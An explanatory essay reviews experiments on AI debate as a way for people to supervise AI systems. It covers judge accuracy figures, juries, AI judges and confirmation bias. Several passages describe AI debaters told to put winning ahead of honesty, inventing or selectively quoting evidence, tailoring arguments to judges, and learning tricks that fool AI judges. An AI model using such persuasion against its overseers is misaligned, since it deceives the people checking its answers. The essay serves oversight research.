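Akbir Khan and colleagues tested more persuasive AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). One method was to have a model write several versions of an argument and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. People who couldn't read the story were right 88% of the time with the most persuasive debaters, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

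The researchers had made both debaters more persuasive, including the one arguing for the wrong answer. A judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins, so the extra skill must have helped the honest side more, as the central claim predicts.

Taken with the 2023 experiment, this suggests that an opponent helps judges more as AI systems get better at arguing. Judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were the weak models of 2023, but they were ten points more accurate with the stronger models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different judges and procedures. The models are also several generations old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

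### What verified quotations contribute

In both experiments, debaters could quote the story, and software checked each quotation against the text so that the judge could see which were genuine. Without this check, Alice could invent a line in which the captain confesses, and Bob could only insist that the line doesn't exist. The check exposes her lie immediately, so Bob doesn't have to spend any words refuting it. Brandolini's law therefore doesn't apply to lies about what the text says.

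Alice can still quote selectively. Suppose the question is why a sailor left his ship, and she quotes him saying that he couldn't stand the noise. He did say that, but about a different ship. Bob can quote the sentence before it, and the judge can compare the two passages without reading anything else. This is much like the final step of a narrowed dispute, although nobody required the debaters to narrow theirs.

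A judge who starts with only the question will also learn something from almost any relevant quotation, whoever chose it. The rise from 60% to 88% therefore combines the benefit of hearing two sides with the benefit of reading extracts from the story. The ten-point lead over consultancy is a better measure of what the opponent added, because a consultant could quote the story too.

Many of the questions people want to use debate for have no text to quote. If Alice says that a program is safe because an attacker could never reach a certain function, no software can mark her reasoning as genuine the way it marks a quotation. Carro and colleagues describe a related concern from earlier research, that hidden texts and verified quotations give debaters only one kind of advantage. Future AI systems will probably also reason better than their judges, and a judge may find this harder to deal with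 than a gap in information.

### Judges with opinions about Covid-19

In 2025, researchers tested debate on people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19, who judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. Some judges saw two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides of each claim, citing sources as evidence. Others saw a single copy argue for one side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers told the debaters to put winning ahead of complete honesty.

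Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The researchers also used claims about climate change, where debate's lead over a single adviser was about four points instead of ten.

On the Covid-19 claims, debate helped both kinds of judge about equally, raising accuracy by 6.9 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 7.0 points among sceptics. The study's best-known figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, measure debate's lead over the single adviser, so they depend partly on how badly the adviser served each group. A test of whether debate changed the difference between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13), so there is no good evidence that debate works better for people with mainstream beliefs.

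This result is encouraging, because sceptics could have used the debate to collect arguments for what they already thought. We would expect some of that from Dan Kahan's account of motivated reasoning. But many judges didn't change their minds. Debate corrected about a third of those who had been strongly confident in a wrong answer.

The debaters rarely won by exposing a contradiction. Two AI models classified the arguments and agreed that debaters used conflicting evidence on 67% of the claims, but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% or 8%. Emotional appeals were also rare. Judges mostly compared two bodies of evidence, which doesn't quite match the central claim that a liar gets caught. They may simply have found more and better sources on the true side.

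### Judges who know little about the subject

People have heard a lot about Covid-19. Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people would have weaker opinions, and chose ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and the discovery of planets around other stars.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that they haven't managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two statements about a detail, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research into them and lost interest. Someone with the false general belief would naturally prefer the false detail.

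The participants then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued about the detail. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that a 1973 American ban had kept it off profitable routes across the country. The other replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there had been nothing to ban. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

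In this condition, 38 of the 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Another 80 people questioned a single copy of the model that argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). The final accuracy of 57.6% is much less certain. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is compatible with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The judges also started below 50%, so they would have improved on average just by guessing again.

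How people changed their minds is a good answer to that criticism. Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the judges had been guessing again, the two groups would have switched about equally often.

People in two other conditions also read a debate and answered the question in the same way before discussing it with anyone. When they are included, there are 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the 16 points in the 92-person condition, but the margin of error falls to about five points. Judges in this experiment therefore did better than chance after a debate, though not by much.

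The single adviser changed more minds than the debaters did, but about as many people switched from right to wrong (18) as from wrong to right (16). Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with the adviser, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. The adviser therefore left judges much more confident but no more accurate, which is a problem if they are supervising an AI system.

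In the 92-person condition, 45 people had started with the false general belief, and more than half of them still chose the false statement about the detail after reading three speeches against it. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, and accuracy among the other 47 rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, but neither change is statistically reliable by itself. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong judges, much the same share as among the confident judges in the Covid-19 experiment.

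Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improved answers to a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed. After reading the debate about the American ban, for instance, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this condition were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but their interval runs from 49% to 67%, so it may not.

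These gains are much smaller than the 28 points that people gained from debates about a hidden story. A judge who hasn't read a story only has to learn what happened in it, while a judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed has to give up a false belief. The debates about science were also short, and the debaters had no verified quotations to settle what was true.

### Do juries judge better?

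Carro and colleagues reused these answers to estimate how well a jury would have done. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took the majority vote in each. Before the debate, 43.1% of the majorities were right, and afterwards 62.5% were. When they gave more weight to confident judges' votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy in the study, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority was. The jurors never met or voted as a group. This made their votes independent, which helps accuracy, but the group verdicts were calculated from individual votes, so the study didn't test how an actual jury would perform.

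Juries did badly when most of their members started with a false belief. After the debate, the majority was right 41.7% of the time in groups where at least two of the three jurors had started with the false general belief, compared with 83.3% where at least two had started with the true one. Recruiting more jurors from the same population wouldn't help, because many of them would share the misconception.

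Talking before voting didn't help either. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Reading the debate had already raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. Seven people switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

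Judges were right more often when they were highly confident. Among people who had read a debate on their own or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher. But only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident, so developers who kept only those would discard nearly three quarters of their data, and a quarter of the judgments they kept would still be wrong.

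### AI judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates, and the results were much less consistent than with human judges.

Most of the larger models, five in all, were right between 85% and 93% of the time before reading anything, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and made no reliable difference to the other three. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate.

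The researchers then tried to imitate misinformed people by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13.1% in this role and ended at 8.1%, so if anything the debate moved it further from the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. I give these figures little weight as evidence about belief, because a model that kept the false belief may only have been staying in character. The researchers had told the models to answer authentically from an assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

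Debate can help AI judges as well as human ones. Khan and colleagues found that when AI judges couldn't read the story, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%, the same 28-point gain that human judges made. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. They point to earlier experiments with AI judges, in which debate beat answering the question directly when the judge couldn't see the relevant text, but made little consistent difference on other tasks.

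AI judges can also match people's accuracy without making the same mistakes. In the Covid-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and the human judges after 70.1%, but claim by claim, the model agreed with the human judge only 67.9% of the time. Agreement was no better, at 66.1%, when researchers told the model the age, politics and Covid-19 beliefs of the person it was standing in for. Someone who used AI judges to find out which tricks work on people would therefore miss some and find others that don't work on people.

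In another part of the Covid-19 experiment, the debaters received the same personal details about the simulated judge and instructions to use them to their advantage. The simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about them. So tailoring arguments to the judge did not make the judges less accurate there, perhaps because the honest debater could do it too.

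Unlike the groups of people, panels of AI judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to hold the true belief and others the false one. Requiring a consensus lowered the share of correct decisions from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even among panels with a majority on the right side, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

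When they weren't required to agree, copies in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those with the true belief abandoned it more often (25.8%) than those with the false belief corrected it (17.7%). Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models did better. In these panels, 27.8% of the minority judges with the false belief corrected it, only 11.1% of those with the true belief abandoned it, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't by itself improve any of the arrangements.

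The researchers note that the panels of identical copies could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The challenge seems weak to me, because no judge in these panels was trying to win, and each was defending an opinion the researchers had assigned to it. The results look more like evidence that copies of one model give in to each other too easily, which is a good reason not to use them as a jury.

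### When the judge knows which answer the AI prefers

In all of these debates, the two sides started on an equal footing. In everyday use, however, a person asks an AI system a question, gets one answer and decides whether to accept it. Someone who knows the system is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks.

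In two experiments reported in 2025, participants saw the system's answer and knew that it was usually correct. In the first, some also saw arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made people more accurate when the system was wrong but gave them no overall advantage.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the system is right about 80 of 100 questions, so a person who always accepts its answer scores 80. Arguments for both sides might lead that person to reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 10 of the 80 right ones. The score would still be 80. Two-sided arguments make people more sceptical of the system's answers, and when the system is usually right, this often leads them to reject correct ones.

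In the second experiment, participants researched the questions online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Kevin Aslett found much the same thing when people searched online to check false news articles.

The same researchers reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on simple ways of supervising AI. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve. They recommend always comparing a method of supervision with accepting the AI system's answer, because judges who are right 88% of the time don't raise the average accuracy of a system that is right 95% of the time.

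A method that catches more wrong answers but also wrongly rejects some good ones could still be worth having for a few important decisions, even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. People want to supervise AI systems largely because a system might give a wrong answer when it matters most, or do so deliberately. Debate also makes it easy to reduce this kind of bias, by not telling the judge which answer the system would have given by itself.

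### What happens when debaters learn from their judges

None of these experiments trained AI debaters on human verdicts, and doing so could change the results a lot. Khan and colleagues used an AI model's preferences to select persuasive arguments before showing the debates to people. Carro and colleagues gave an existing model instructions and didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed. They acknowledge that their figures describe average performance, because each debater defended a fixed statement and couldn't choose the claim the judge was most likely to get wrong.

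The experiments that trained AI systems on verdicts used AI judges, and the critic's tricks included using capital letters. People would probably see through such tricks, but they might miss the ones a debater learned from thousands of their own verdicts.

One likely reason why nobody has tried it here is the time human judging takes. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of it. At ten minutes per verdict, a thousand hours produces 6,000 verdicts, which is a reasonable number for measuring accuracy but a small one for training a model only on who won.

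The judges also lacked the protection that narrowing the dispute is supposed to provide. They read free-form speeches and picked the side they believed, with no single-flaw rule and no final step. (OpenAI's experiments with human debaters required narrowing, but no later experiment described here has.) In the debate about supersonic flight, the sides disagreed about whether a working airliner existed. Narrowing could have reduced that to whether Concorde carried paying passengers in 1976, which the judge could look up in a minute. The debater who denied it would then have lost. On questions like this, 57.6% may be well below what debate can achieve.

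### Which part of debate helps?

Even where debate clearly beat consultancy, the reason is unclear because the two setups differed in several ways. In the experiment on science and technology, debate judges read up to 600 words covering both answers and couldn't ask questions, while consultancy judges heard the case for one answer and could ask about it. Debate judges also earned more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48, and neither group's pay depended on getting the answer right.

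So the debate judges may have benefited from the rebuttals, or just from seeing a case for the true answer, which half of the consultancy judges never saw. The experiments by Parrish and colleagues come closest to separating these two explanations, since one gave judges only opening arguments and the other added replies. But neither version helped the judges, so there was no benefit to attribute to either cause.

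A better experiment would change one feature at a time. Comparing judges who read a whole debate with judges who read two speeches of the same total length that don't respond to each other would show what rebuttal adds. Offering half of the judges a bonus for accuracy would test the effect of an incentive. Requiring the debaters to end on one checkable claim would test whether it helps to narrow the dispute.

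Each of these comparisons would need far more judges than researchers have used so far. If a bonus raised accuracy from 58% to 68%, an experiment with 92 judges in each group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An 80% chance would require about 360 judges in each group.
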